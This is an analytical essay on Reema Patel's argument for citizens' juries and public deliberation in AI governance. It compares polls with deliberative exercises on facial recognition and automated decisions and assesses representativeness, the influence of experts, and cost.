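# Reema Patel's case for citizens' juries and public deliberation in AI governance

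## Who Reema Patel is and why Patel wants public deliberation on AI

Reema Patel is a British researcher who specialises in public engagement, which means involving ordinary people in decisions that officials, experts or companies would otherwise make alone. Patel argues that AI can deliver its benefits only with broad public support. She thinks governments and developers should build that support partly through deliberation, a structured discussion in which people learn about an issue, hear competing evidence, weigh trade-offs and reach considered views. One common form is the citizens' jury, a deliberately diverse group of usually about 10 to 30 members of the public that hears evidence and makes recommendations.

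Patel came to AI from economic policy. At the Royal Society of Arts (RSA), a London charity, she led the Citizens' Economic Council, which influenced the Bank of England's public engagement strategy, according to Response-ability's profile *Reema Patel*. In 2018 she joined the founding team of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body on data and AI, and went on to run its public deliberation work. Research Live's *Ipsos Mori appoints new head of deliberative engagement in the UK* reported that her projects there covered facial recognition, health data and contact tracing, and that she left after four years to join the polling company Ipsos. She later founded a research firm, Elgon Social. Tech Policy Press' *Reema Patel* lists her as its chief executive, as a researcher at the Digital Good Network, a British academic programme, and as director of the Global Citizens' Assembly,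 whose 105 members met online in 2026. That profile is undated, but the network's funding runs to 2027, according to Birmingham Museums' *Digital Good Network*, so her post there is probably current. Her directorship is unconfirmed for late 2026 because Global Citizens' Assembly's *A global network driving citizen-led governance* names partners and advisers but no staff.

### How a citizens' jury runs

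Organisers invite people at random, then choose a smaller group from those who accept so that its mix of age, gender, ethnicity and social background resembles the population's. This method is called stratified selection, and a group chosen this way is called a mini-public. *Citizens' assemblies*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, divides the group's work into three phases: learning, deliberation and decision making.

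In the learning phase, experts, campaigners and other interested parties give presentations and answer questions. An advisory group of people with differing views often checks the material for balance. Members then talk in small groups and full sessions. Facilitators who are independent of the body that commissioned the exercise run these discussions and help members consider one another's views and the trade-offs of each option. At the end, members agree on conclusions, usually recommendations for policymakers.

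Snohomish County in Washington State applied this process to its own use of AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends to discuss issues including bias, accuracy and the environmental footprint of data centres. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Members spent over 1,000 hours on the process in total, or at least 25 hours each.

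Public deliberation differs from an opinion poll mainly in the time participants spend on evidence. A poll records many people's existing opinions. A focus group involves discussion, but a researcher convenes it to learn how people react, and its members don't have to make a recommendation. An open consultation accepts comments from anyone who chooses to reply, so it tends to attract people who already care about the subject.

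A citizens' assembly is the same process as a citizens' jury but larger, usually with 50 to 150 members. The boundary between the two is loose. Organisers in Snohomish County called their group of 40 a civic assembly, while the juries in an international database average 46 members, according to the Institute for Government. Those juries met for five days on average, compared with nine for assemblies.

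### The argument of the 2019 essay

Patel (2019), in *Public deliberation could help address AI’s legitimacy problem in 2019*, made the case for using these methods on AI. The essay is a short blog post that lists twelve recommendations. The argument that connects them has four steps:

1. AI needs public legitimacy, which Patel defines as the "broad base of public support" that allows companies, designers and public servants to develop AI with beneficial results.
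2. The scandals of 2018 damaged that legitimacy, and not only for the organisations at fault. Patel names the Cambridge Analytica affair (the misuse of Facebook data for political advertising), the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving Uber, a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, and the mistaken deportation of UK residents. In her account, people who wanted to use AI and data for social good paid part of the price.
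3. Experts and citizens each hold knowledge that the other lacks, so there are problems neither group can solve alone.
4. Public deliberation should therefore run through the whole life of a technology, from its conception and design to its deployment and regulation.

The essay gives little evidence for its claim about the 2018 scandals. Patel cites no survey of public support before and after, and she does not explain what part AI played in the deportations. Her later work offers somewhat better evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory data stewardship* (2021), of which Patel was the lead author, cites a 2020 finding by a British government advisory body that public trust in data sharing was "tenuous". It also cites more relevant cases, such as the backlash against care.data, a scheme to pool English patients' medical records. This is decent evidence that trust was low, but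 weaker evidence for what the argument needs to show, which is that one company's scandal reduces support for another organisation's worthwhile project.

The claim about shared knowledge is easier to accept. Engineers can measure how often a face recognition system makes mistakes, but they can't determine from that how many mistakes are tolerable in return for catching a suspect, or how it feels to live under the cameras. Still, the claim supports public influence in general rather than juries in particular, because citizens can also pass on what they know through complaints, trade unions, campaigns and elections.

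Patel seems to accept this, because several of the twelve recommendations don't involve a jury. One is to listen to conversations already under way in civil society, since specially convened forums are costly. Another is to support civic action like that of the Google employees who pressed the company not to bid for a Pentagon contract. She reasons that even trustworthy technology may lack legitimacy if it depends on powerful people making the right choices in isolation.

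Patel proposes scaling up citizens' juries so that the public can write a national action plan for AI together with government and regulators. She modelled this on juries that the RSA ran with the AI company DeepMind and on others that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, was then preparing. She also wants a standing "public deliberation infrastructure" that gives technologists a continuing incentive to respond as public values shift. Experimental teams of citizens, engagement specialists, service designers and developers would develop methods fast enough to keep up with the technology.

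Patel does not expect deliberation to match the industry's speed entirely. She asks technology companies to compromise and slow down somewhat, and presents this as a test for organisations that pride themselves on moving fast and breaking things. She says that moving "slightly more slowly" would benefit companies and society in the longer term, but she does not estimate the delay, which a developer racing competitors would want to know.

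Patel's view of the public is also in tension with what juries usually produce. She writes of "publics" in the plural, with unequal power and no single voice, and warns that statements everyone can agree to are often lowest common denominators. She would rather find the stories that connect people. But a jury normally ends in agreed recommendations, and a national action plan would need many of them.

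### The participation spectrum

The 2021 report answers a practical question the essay left open, which is how much power the public should have over a given decision. Patel and five colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed more than 100 cases of public involvement in the use of data and arranged the methods on a participation spectrum. They adapted the spectrum from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which was meant to separate real transfers of power from empty rituals.

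| Level | What the public can do | An example from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Find out how an organisation uses data | Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers of the algorithms in their public services, which anyone can inspect |
| Consult | Give views before a decision | CityVerve, a project to fit Manchester with connected sensors, drew 1,000 people to workshops |
| Involve | Learn, deliberate and advise | The Danish Board of Technology sent reports by panels of citizens to parliament |
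| Collaborate | Negotiate trade-offs with the people in charge | The Wellcome Trust, a health research charity, began designing a mental-health databank with young people in India, South Africa and the UK |
| Empower | Make the decisions | Salus Coop, a health-data cooperative in Barcelona, worked with citizens on a licence that binds researchers who use members' data |

Citizens' juries usually belong at the "involve" level. Patel and her colleagues put the RSA and DeepMind juries there, along with the Information Commissioner's Office juries on explaining AI decisions and their own institute's Citizens' Biometrics Council. Critics regard it as a weakness that members of such groups only advise the people who make the decisions.

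Advice can still influence policy. The Danish board had a legal duty to inform citizens and politicians about new technology and received an annual subsidy. When its panels advised against public funding for food irradiation and genetic modification, parliament endorsed the advice. The board lost its statutory status in 2011, after cuts in public funding, and a non-profit foundation succeeded it.

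A jury's place on the spectrum depends on how the sponsor uses it. It would count as collaboration if a data-sharing scheme built deliberation into its rules, so that members could bargain over who gets access and on what terms. Patel and her colleagues saw promise in this, but in 2021 they had found no successful pilot in a data-sharing partnership.

They also don't treat the top of the spectrum as right for everyone. Cooperatives like Salus ask a lot of their members and can shut out people who lack time, money or confidence. Where the public already firmly supports a use of data, the authors think openness and ordinary consultation may be enough. Patel's position therefore applies best to contested uses for which society has not yet settled the rules, and is not a demand for a jury on every AI system.

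The report also presents participation as a complement to legal rights, such as those in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European data protection law, not a replacement for them. Even if a jury approved of a hospital sharing records with a company, the hospital would still have to meet its legal obligations to each patient.

Deliberation adds a collective view. The authors point out that individuals can rarely negotiate over their data rights, and that asking each person for consent does little to make people consider the wider benefits to society. A jury can weigh benefits and harms to society as a whole. The authors also expect some of these deliberative exercises to influence future rights and regulation.

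### Support, rightness and authority

Patel's case rests on the idea that AI needs legitimacy, which Patel defines in the descriptive sense. Political theorists say an institution has descriptive legitimacy when people in fact accept it, and normative legitimacy when it deserves their acceptance. The 2021 report keeps Patel's definition almost unchanged and calls the developers' share of this legitimacy a "social license to build".

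Support in this sense does not make a decision right. A majority could back a policing system that mostly misidentifies a minority, or reject a medical database that would save lives. Patel's definition mentions beneficial outcomes but does not specify who judges the benefit. She gives a better answer elsewhere in the Ada Lovelace Institute report, where legal rights stay in force whatever a jury recommends. The report also recommends that organisations ask who stands to gain or lose most from a system and who is missing from its data, and that they use lived-experience panels, whose members are recruited because they know a problem such as discrimination at first hand. These measures give minorities some protection against a popular mistake, but they do not show that a deliberation's outcome is correct, and Patel does not claim that they do.

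Another problem with a descriptive definition of legitimacy is that a company could in principle meet it by winning broad support with a good advertising campaign. Patel clearly does not want that. In the essay she insists that governance must itself be trustworthy, and the report rejects practices that manipulate people and warns that consultation can lend legitimacy to decisions already made. But these normative standards are not part of the definition. I think the argument would be stronger if legitimacy meant only support that survives honest information and open disagreement, because deliberation aims to produce that kind of support.

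Elected governments raise a different difficulty because they already have a mandate and the legal authority to decide. According to the Institute for Government, critics worry that citizens' assemblies could undermine elected representatives, or that politicians could use them to bypass the civil service. Supporters respond that good design and willing politicians reduce these risks but don't remove them. Patel served eight years as a local councillor, according to NatCen's *Reema Patel*, but neither the 2019 essay nor the 2021 report contains a reply to the objection. In the report, a public "mandate" means established public support on a particular question, not an election result.

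One reply within her framework is that a jury at the "involve" level takes no authority away from parliament, and the Danish board advised elected politicians for decades. A general election also combines hundreds of issues into one vote, so the result is weak evidence of what voters think of face recognition. The objection has less force when juries consider decisions made by companies, which nobody elected and which make many of the important choices about AI. Companies must obey the law, but the law often leaves those choices to them.

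Campaigners now also make the legitimacy argument at the global level, where there is no elected government for a citizens' forum to undermine. A July 2026 white paper by people from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Iswe Foundation (which convenes the Global Citizens' Assembly) and two other organisations called for a "citizens' track" in international AI governance, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). The paper's summary, in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, argues that AI deployment and governance will "lack legitimacy and risk public backlash" unless affected people help shape the decisions. This is close to Patel's 2019 premise but is not evidence of her current views. Verhulst (2024) had already pointed out that no global public authority has the power to enforce what a global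 assembly on AI recommends, and proposed local, regional and European Union assemblies instead.

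## What opinion polls miss and how informed discussion changes views

An opinion poll measures what people think now, often about systems they have never heard of, while a deliberation estimates what they would think after learning about the subject and debating it. The two results can differ, so a government that looks only at polls may ban something people would accept on reflection, or permit something they would reject. Patel's case for deliberation depends on this claim, although neither her 2019 essay nor her later article on the 2024 British election states it outright.

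### What Patel uses polls for

Patel comes closest to stating what opinion polls miss in *Informing the 2024 Election Agenda*, though she does not criticise polls there. She wrote the article while she was head of deliberative engagement at Ipsos. She uses Ipsos surveys to rank voters' concerns, with the economy and inflation at the top and the National Health Service (NHS) close behind. She then uses deliberations that Ipsos ran between 2022 and 2024 to show what people wanted done about such problems and which trade-offs worried them.

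One of these deliberations dealt with NHS waiting lists in Coventry and Warwickshire. Participants broadly agreed that fairness mattered but disagreed about what it required. Some put clinical urgency first, while others wanted more equal health outcomes. They widely accepted the use of data about a patient's medical condition to set priorities. They were divided over using data about social circumstances, partly because it could lead the health service to generalise about groups and overlook the individual. A poll that asked whether waiting lists should be fair would have missed this disagreement. But Patel's article only illustrates the claim and doesn't test it, because she gives no figures for how many people held each view or changed their minds.

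Patel led the Ada Lovelace Institute's research on public attitudes as well as its deliberations, and she has used a poll to argue for juries. Ipsos' *Citizens' juries and assemblies are welcome*, a statement by her colleagues there, cites a 2018 RSA report with Patel as its first-named author. In a survey for the RSA, 47% of respondents said they would place more trust in economic institutions that involved citizens through jury-style events. Respondents had to imagine these events, which most had presumably never attended, so the finding has the same weakness that deliberation is supposed to correct.

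Peppin, a colleague in the programme Patel led, wrote in *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council* (2021) that surveys describe attitudes across a population, whereas deliberation helps explain why people hold their opinions and "what they would advise when informed".

### The RSA's poll and jury on automated decisions

In April 2018 the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,074 British adults for the RSA about automated decision systems, computer systems that make decisions about people or help someone make them. According to the RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology*, 32% knew that organisations used AI to make decisions. Only 14% knew that automated systems were used in the workplace, and 9% knew that they were used in criminal justice. Yet 60% opposed their use in recruitment and criminal justice.

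Even if all of the 9% who knew about the systems opposed their use in criminal justice, the other 51 percentage points of opposition must have come from people who learned about it from the survey. These people made up at least 85% of the opponents.

Their opposition still has value, because a person can object to a computer influencing a prison sentence without knowing whether any court uses one. But the poll could not show whether these people objected to automation in principle, or whether better data, a human decision-maker or a right of appeal would have satisfied them.

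The RSA asked its citizens' jury that kind of question. Between 25 and 29 people from England and Wales met for four days between May and October 2018 and questioned 24 expert witnesses. DeepMind paid for the jury. Jurors had to decide under what conditions, if any, organisations should use automated decision systems, and their answers depended heavily on the setting:

- **Recruitment:** Some jurors liked the idea of a system that would judge every applicant consistently. Others would not trust one without knowing how its developers had trained it. Jurors were more open to using such systems for pay rises and promotions. One preferred software to her manager because she believed her employer discriminated against her on the basis of age.
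- **Healthcare:** Jurors broadly supported automated systems in the NHS. The RSA attributed this to trust in the health service and awareness of its shortage of money.
- **Criminal justice:** Jurors were wary of a Durham police tool that predicted whether people under arrest would reoffend. They questioned its 62% accuracy and its use of postcodes. They were more hostile to police facial recognition, mainly because they thought the police were institutionally racist and would use it accordingly.

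The jury's conditions included independent audits, a right of appeal, a legal requirement to explain decisions, and human involvement in important ones. Someone who wanted all of these could still have told YouGov that they opposed the systems in use in 2018. The conditions therefore suggest what opponents might want changed, but they do not show that four days of discussion made anyone less opposed. The RSA published no vote by the jurors on YouGov's question, before or after they met.

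The RSA aimed for a jury split roughly equally between people with positive, negative and neutral attitudes to technology. If 60% of the public opposed these uses, such a group may have been more favourable than the public before it heard any evidence. The RSA claims only that the process "seemed to assuage some of the more alarmist concerns". One juror reported having more questions and more uncertainty than before. That can be a sensible response to learning about a difficult subject, but a poll would probably have recorded it as "don't know".

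### Facial recognition in surveys and in a citizens' council

The Ada Lovelace Institute studied facial recognition through both polling and public deliberation, which allows a closer comparison of the two. Its report *Beyond face value* (2019) presented a YouGov survey of 4,109 British adults. Of these, 90% were aware of the technology and 53% said they knew something about it, but only 5% said they knew a lot.

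Even so, respondents distinguished sharply between uses of facial recognition. About 70% thought the police should use it in criminal investigations, 54% approved of it for unlocking phones, and 50% for replacing passports at airports. Few wanted supermarkets to use it to track shoppers (7%), schools to monitor pupils (6%), or employers to assess job candidates (4%). People with little technical knowledge can evidently still have consistent views about who should benefit from a technology.

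But some of the support rested on factual mistakes. Among respondents who were comfortable with police use, 24% gave as a reason that the technology did not discriminate by race or gender, and 18% said that it was accurate. At the time, British police trials had reported that more than 90% of matches were wrong, and facial recognition typically made more errors with women and people of colour. This is good evidence that polls can mislead, because some respondents might have answered differently if they had known the error rates.

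In 2020 the institute convened the Citizens' Biometrics Council to consider facial recognition and other technologies that identify people by their bodies or voices. Fifty people from the Bristol and Manchester areas took part in 60 hours of workshops between February and October, which moved online because of the pandemic. They studied news reports, academic research, policy papers and information from companies, and questioned police strategists, developers, regulators and campaigners. An oversight group advised on the evidence and helped keep it balanced. Its members, listed on the Ada Lovelace Institute's *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* project page, included a senior Metropolitan Police official, a director of the identity-checking company Yoti and the deputy director of the non-profit The Engine Room.

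Council members wrote roughly 30 recommendations in small groups. The institute did not ask all 50 members to agree on them, and Peppin warns readers to treat them as a range of conclusions, not a consensus.

| Issue | Survey of 4,109 adults, 2019 | Council of 50 people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Police use | 55% wanted the government to restrict it to specific circumstances | Mixed views on crime prevention; no large-scale rollout of biometrics before legislation |
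| Consent | 46% agreed that people should be able to consent or opt out, and 28% disagreed | Private companies should ask people to opt in; possible exceptions for health and national security |
| Commercial use | 77% were uncomfortable with shops tracking customers | Companies should not sell biometric data or share it with one another |
| Accuracy | 18% of people comfortable with police use cited accuracy as a reason | One recommendation asked for 99% in policing and at least 95% elsewhere; another asked for 100% |
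| Oversight | Majority support for government limits on the police | An independent body with licensing powers, and penalties for companies that break the rules |

Council members and survey respondents both wanted limits on the police, valued consent and distrusted commercial uses. The council mostly added detail and reasons. Members pointed out, for example, that opting out is not a real choice if it means losing access to a service. They also saw that criminals would opt out of police cameras if everyone had the right to. A pollster could test these ideas on thousands of people, but only after someone had thought of them.

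Not every recommendation was practical, even after sixty hours of discussion. No facial recognition system can guarantee that it will never make a mistake, so a requirement of 100% accuracy would amount to a ban. The council's report doesn't give the number of members who wanted one.

More recent surveys show how much the wording of a question still matters. In February 2025 a research agency surveyed 3,216 people for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which reported that 78% were comfortable with police using facial recognition to find missing people and 77% with using it to identify suspects after an incident. Comfort fell to 72% for locating suspects at large events and 63% for monitoring crowds at protests. It was lowest, at 61%, for officers checking a person's identity with a mobile device. That figure rose when respondents learned the legal grounds for such checks, so even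 a short explanation can shift answers in a poll. The researchers warn against comparing these results directly with the 2019 survey, because the questions and response scales differed.

*Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), a Home Office report, shows an even wider gap. In a survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales, 64% supported police use of the technology in general, but 97% said it was at least sometimes acceptable for police to compare a picture from a crime scene with their database. A minister who wanted to expand police use could cite the 97%, though it is weak evidence of support for scanning crowds. Only 25% of respondents had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use of the technology.

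The same survey suggests that more information may do little to change some people's minds. Among respondents who trusted the police completely, 81% supported police use of facial recognition, compared with 30% of those who did not trust them at all. If people are mostly judging the police, a presentation about error rates may not sway them. Similarly, the RSA's jurors welcomed automated systems in a health service they trusted and resisted them in a police force they did not trust.

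### Measuring views before and after

Neither the RSA jury nor the Citizens' Biometrics Council can show how far deliberation changes opinion. To measure that, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions before and after they deliberate. Deliberative Polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, works this way. Participants complete a questionnaire, read balanced information, talk in small groups, question a panel of competing experts, and then answer the questionnaire again. They do not have to agree on recommendations.

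Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a forum on AI chatbots that Stanford University ran with Meta. In the forum, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met by video in 166 small groups, on a platform that used AI to help moderate. They discussed questions such as whether chatbots should remember users' past conversations, seem human, or serve as romantic partners. Stanford CDDRL reports that participants had a more positive view of AI's impact afterwards, and that the shift was most notable among people previously unfamiliar with AI. The attitudes of AI users and non-users also moved closer together.

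Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues found a similar change in an experiment on AI in public services, summarised by Stanford CDDRL. Participants considered the use of AI to decide where to settle refugees, whom to place on a welfare-to-work programme and whom to release on parole. Overall, they became more supportive of these uses after learning about them.

Both studies had control groups, made up of people who answer the questions twice but do not deliberate. Without such a group, researchers could mistake the effect of a news story, or of simply answering the same questions again, for the effect of deliberation. Suppose support for a policy rises from 40% to 52% among participants and from 40% to 45% in the control group. The deliberation then accounts for 7 percentage points of the rise, not 12:

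(52 − 40) − (45 − 40) = 7

The comparison is most reliable when researchers randomly assign willing people to the two groups. If they compare people who chose to attend with people who refused, the groups may differ in curiosity, free time or openness to persuasion. Random assignment removes this problem within the study, but it does not show that people who would never attend would react the same way.

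Researchers have since used the method on more specific questions about AI. In October 2025 Stanford convened 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about consumers. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes this exercise, which also included control groups. A month later, according to Stanford FSI, 503 people in the United States and India discussed how companies should develop and deploy AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. These subjects suit Patel's argument because few people have settled opinions about the details of an algorithm law. But with only 52 people in the Colorado group, researchers can be confident only about large shifts in its views.

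Learning more about AI may not always make people more favourable to it. In the Home Office survey, men, Black respondents and people with degrees were more likely than others both to have heard about police facial recognition and to oppose it. People aged 55 and over had also heard more, but they were more supportive. These correlations may reflect other differences between the groups, but they suggest that the effect of learning about AI depends on what people learn and how it relates to their own experience.

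### What causes the change

A control group can show that an event changed people's views, but not which part of the event did so. The cause might be the evidence, the experts' choice of emphasis, the facilitator or the other participants.

In *Researching public trust in datafication*, Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022) examined these influences in a jury they ran in 2019. Twelve people met for one day to decide what would make data-driven systems trustworthy. Two of the researchers acted as the experts and the third as the facilitator. Jurors recorded their feelings during the day and revised their list of criteria after hearing evidence.

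Before any expert spoke, the jurors spent an hour discussing voice assistants, facial recognition and other systems. Afterwards they felt more concerned and less trusting, and none reported feeling more positive. Helen Kennedy then gave a talk on five benefits and five risks. The last risk was that people defer to computers because they seem objective. Most of the question session was about this risk, and the jurors then added six criteria to their list, four of them directly related to it.

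None of the six made the jurors' top five that morning, so Kennedy's talk did not simply replace their priorities. By the end of the day, the jury had agreed on five criteria, and one was the need for "human fail-safes". Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the choice of what to present shaped the result. Another expert might have ended with privacy, and the jury might then have made a different recommendation. The study had only 12 jurors and no second group that heard a different talk, so it cannot measure the size of this effect, but the order of events makes the influence hard to dismiss.

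The researchers also compared the jury with their own survey on the same subject. Survey respondents strongly disliked the usual arrangement, in which a company controls people's data in exchange for a service, and ranked it last by a wide margin. The jurors ranked it third out of five, after discussing at length how difficult the alternatives would be to introduce. We can't tell from the change in ranking alone whether the jurors' judgment was more realistic or too cautious about reform.

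Other juries on AI have had similar problems. Kennedy and colleagues note that the ICO's report on its juries about explaining AI decisions acknowledged a possible bias in the evidence. The evidence stressed the accuracy of AI systems and left out their limitations, which may have led jurors to undervalue explanations. Patel had cited these juries as examples to build on in her 2019 essay, before the ICO reported on them.

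Facilitators can also narrow a discussion. The RSA found that its jurors worried throughout the process about losing their jobs to machines. Its facilitators steered them back to the set question and reassured them that automated systems were meant to support workers. The steering had limited effect, since the jurors still asked for policies to protect people from unemployment, but it shows how a sponsor's definition of the topic can push aside something the public cares about more.

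Group pressure is harder to detect. One RSA juror said that the group's opinions had converged, which could mean that the arguments were persuasive or that people had grown tired of disagreeing. Private questionnaires reduce the pressure to conform. If a forum has many small groups, researchers can also check whether people move towards the majority view in their own group, whatever that view is. If they do, some of the change probably comes from the influence of other members rather than the evidence.

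Organisers could separate the other influences by giving some participants only the written briefing and having others hear equally qualified experts with a different emphasis. If participants reached similar conclusions after hearing either panel of experts, a government could have more confidence in those conclusions. This would cost more than a single jury, and it would not show that the new views were better than the old ones. To show that, researchers would need evidence that participants had corrected factual errors, could explain the strongest objections to their own position, and held the same views months later. Even then, well-informed people can disagree about how much privacy to give up for safety.

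Patel does not discuss the influence of experts in either the 2019 essay or the 2024 article. Her colleagues at Ipsos recommend independent facilitators and an oversight group for the materials. Kennedy and colleagues think choosing different experts would not remove their influence, because expertise is shaped by both social structures and the individual expert and so is never neutral. They would rather have organisers disclose how they shaped the process, and they published the slides and notes from their own jury.

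Deliberation also does not measure the broad public support that Patel's definition of legitimacy requires. It shows only that such support might exist if everyone had taken part. When the Citizens' Biometrics Council ended, only its 50 members had learned about biometrics from it. A company that relied on a jury's approval could still face a backlash from the rest of the public.

Patel partly addresses this in her 2019 essay by calling for public education about AI and data that reaches beyond "a group of self-selecting individuals". Ipsos suggests a more direct remedy, which is to ask a wider sample of people who have not deliberated what they think of the jury's recommendations. Giving half of them the jurors' reasons as well would test whether those reasons persuade people who did not take part in the jury.

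## Whether small groups can represent the public, at what scale and cost

A citizens' jury has few members, so its conclusions depend heavily on who they are. Critics doubt that such a small group can represent the public. They also object that good deliberation is slow and expensive, and that a jury in one town or country has little influence over companies that sell AI worldwide.

### Matching the population

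Suppose an organiser draws 25 names at random from a large population and all 25 people take part. Each name has a 95% chance of coming from outside a group that makes up 5% of the population. The chance that the jury contains nobody from that group is therefore:

0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

The jury's votes are also an imprecise guide to wider opinion. If opinion is evenly divided, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is about 20 percentage points:

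1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.196

Larger groups do better, but even 100 people can easily miss a very small minority.

| Size of random group | Chance of having nobody from 5% of the population | Chance of having nobody from 1% of the population | Margin of error when opinion is evenly divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54% | 89% | 28 points |
| 25 | 28% | 78% | 20 points |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 14 points |
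| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 10 points |

If a jury of 25 voted 17 to 8 for a proposal, 68% of its members would support it. That result is compatible with support of about 50% to 86% among a public that had heard the same evidence.

Stratified selection ensures that a group has a member on the jury, provided the organiser selects for the trait that defines it. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the population would be due 1.25 seats on a jury of 25, so the organiser reserves one for it rather than relying on chance.

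Quotas do much less for the margin of error, because they help only as far as the chosen traits predict opinions. If 60% of women and 40% of men support a system, reserving the right number of seats for each sex cuts the margin on a jury of 25 from 19.6 points to 19.2. Trust in the police would be a more useful trait for a jury on facial recognition, because support for police use in the Home Office survey was 81% among the most trusting people and 30% among the least trusting. But even if each of those groups made up half the population, quotas for trust would only reduce the margin to about 17 points.

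A panel can also meet its quota for every trait and still miss combinations of traits. In 2023 Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, convened a People's Panel on AI alongside the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Tennison and Davies's *Let's give people power over AI* reports that the panel's 11 members reflected the country's diversity in age, gender, ethnicity, familiarity with AI, region, rural or urban location and local deprivation. If each of the seven traits had only two categories, there would be 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and 11 people could cover at most 11 of them. The panel could have had the right shares of rural residents and of people new to AI without including anyone who was both.

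Quotas can't fully correct for people who turn down the invitation. Those who accept may be more curious about AI, or more confident that officials will listen, and organisers can't balance these traits unless someone has recorded them.

These limits are good reasons not to read a jury's vote as a poll. They matter much less if the aim is to find out what worries people and why. If one person in ten has a particular concern, a random group of 25 has a 93% chance of including at least one person who shares it.

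### Including the people most affected

A jury can match the population and still give almost no voice to the people a system harms. Suppose a fraud-detection system wrongly accuses one person in a hundred. If juries of 25 were drawn at random, 78% would include nobody it had wrongly accused. Most of the rest would include just one such person, whom the other 24 jurors could outvote.

The Data Justice Lab (2022), a research group at Cardiff University, noted that the uneven effects of data analytics had led to calls to prioritise affected and marginalised groups. It concluded that organisers have to balance this against representing society as a whole. A Tech Policy Press article on participatory AI argues for starting with the most affected people, but notes that some practitioners prioritise the general public or a system's users instead.

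Patel accepts much of this criticism. In 2019 she wrote that "the power gradient is steeper than we might wish to acknowledge" between different groups of the public. She proposes running outreach and lived-experience panels alongside juries, as several programmes she worked on did.

The RSA's Citizens' Economic Council had a companion outreach programme, On the Road. It worked on economic inclusion in places with high levels of deprivation, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2021 report. Such outreach can reach some people who would never answer a letter inviting them to a jury.

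The Ada Lovelace Institute held Community Voice workshops in addition to its Citizens' Biometrics Council. Patel and Peppin drew on both in the institute's *Making visible the invisible* (2020), where they argued that inequalities of power and privilege can operate through technology. They began with the Macpherson report, which found the Metropolitan Police institutionally racist, and stressed that institutional racism is harder to see than individual racism. That is a strong reason to seek out lived experience, because people who have never faced this treatment may not think to ask an expert about it, however long they deliberate.

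A more recent example is Public Voices in AI, a British research project that sought to put the most affected and underrepresented people "front and centre", in the words of RAi UK's *Public Voices in AI*. Patel was on the project team, and community-run organisations played a key role in reaching the public, according to the University of Sheffield's *Public Voices in AI*. The project's 2025 framework explains how to involve people at different stages of AI development, on a scale from low to high power. Like the 2021 report, it draws on Arnstein's ladder and a later participation spectrum. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *A Framework and Self Assessment Workbook, Public Voices in AI* lists the website of Patel's firm, Elgon Social, as the framework's address.

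The project also had an advisory panel of citizens from varied backgrounds. Its members wrote in Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025) that they were still not technology experts but were "experts in our own lives".

These additions ensure that affected people are heard, which random selection can't guarantee, but they don't necessarily give them much power. In the 2021 report, Patel and her colleagues discuss lived-experience panels mainly at the "consult" level, one step below the "involve" level, where they place juries. With police technology, a cross-section of the public could end up advising on policy while the people officers stop most often only give their views beforehand. The Wellcome Trust's mental-health databank is a better model because young people with mental health conditions worked on its design.

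The 2021 report also has no rule for when a jury and a lived-experience panel disagree, so a sponsor could choose whichever answer it preferred. Organisers could reduce this risk by presenting the panel's evidence to the jury and then publishing the panel's response to the jury's recommendations.

### Money, time and speed

Patel and her colleagues concede much of the objection about cost. They write in the 2021 report that good deliberation can take "considerable resources", human and financial, and often takes months. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to bring public views into a field that moves as fast as AI, and that a long process limits who can take part.

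Ipsos recommends paying participants, which makes it easier for people on low incomes to attend. But carers and shift workers need more than payment to free up several weekends.

Patel and her colleagues first reply that deliberation should be reserved for contested questions. This would save money, but someone has to find out whether a use of data already has firm public support. A poll is the obvious way to do that, but polls are least reliable for unfamiliar systems, which most need deliberation. A sponsor could also call a question settled to avoid paying for a jury. A safer rule would require deliberation whenever a system could do serious harm and few people had heard of it, even if a poll showed majority support.

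Another reply is to use faster online formats. Sciencewise, a government-funded public dialogue programme, tested one called the Sounding Board in 2017. The Ada Lovelace Institute and three engagement organisations tried another in 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdown. *Rapid online deliberation on Covid-19 technologies*, by McKeon, Patel and colleagues, announced the trial and presented it as a method for times when traditional deliberation was impossible.

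In May and June 2020, twenty-eight members of the public discussed symptom tracking, digital contact tracing and immunity certificates. They deliberated for just over nine hours, in seven virtual workshops over three weeks, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *A rapid online deliberation on COVID-19 technologies* (2020). The institute published its findings on 17 August in *Confidence in a crisis?* (2020). The whole exercise therefore took about three months, most of it after the workshops.

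Nine hours is roughly a third of the time members of the Snohomish County assembly spent on AI. Nine hours may be enough to judge one kind of app, but it leaves less time to question experts or revisit a difficult trade-off. Online meetings remove the need to travel but can exclude people with poor internet access or no private space at home.

The People's Panel on AI instead saved time on preparation. Its organisers took six weeks from design to delivery, according to Connected by Data (2024). Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (2023) announced 12 randomly selected members, 11 of whom took part. They spent four days in London, where they questioned experts, attended sessions of the AI Fringe (a series of public events around the summit), and agreed on seven recommendations.

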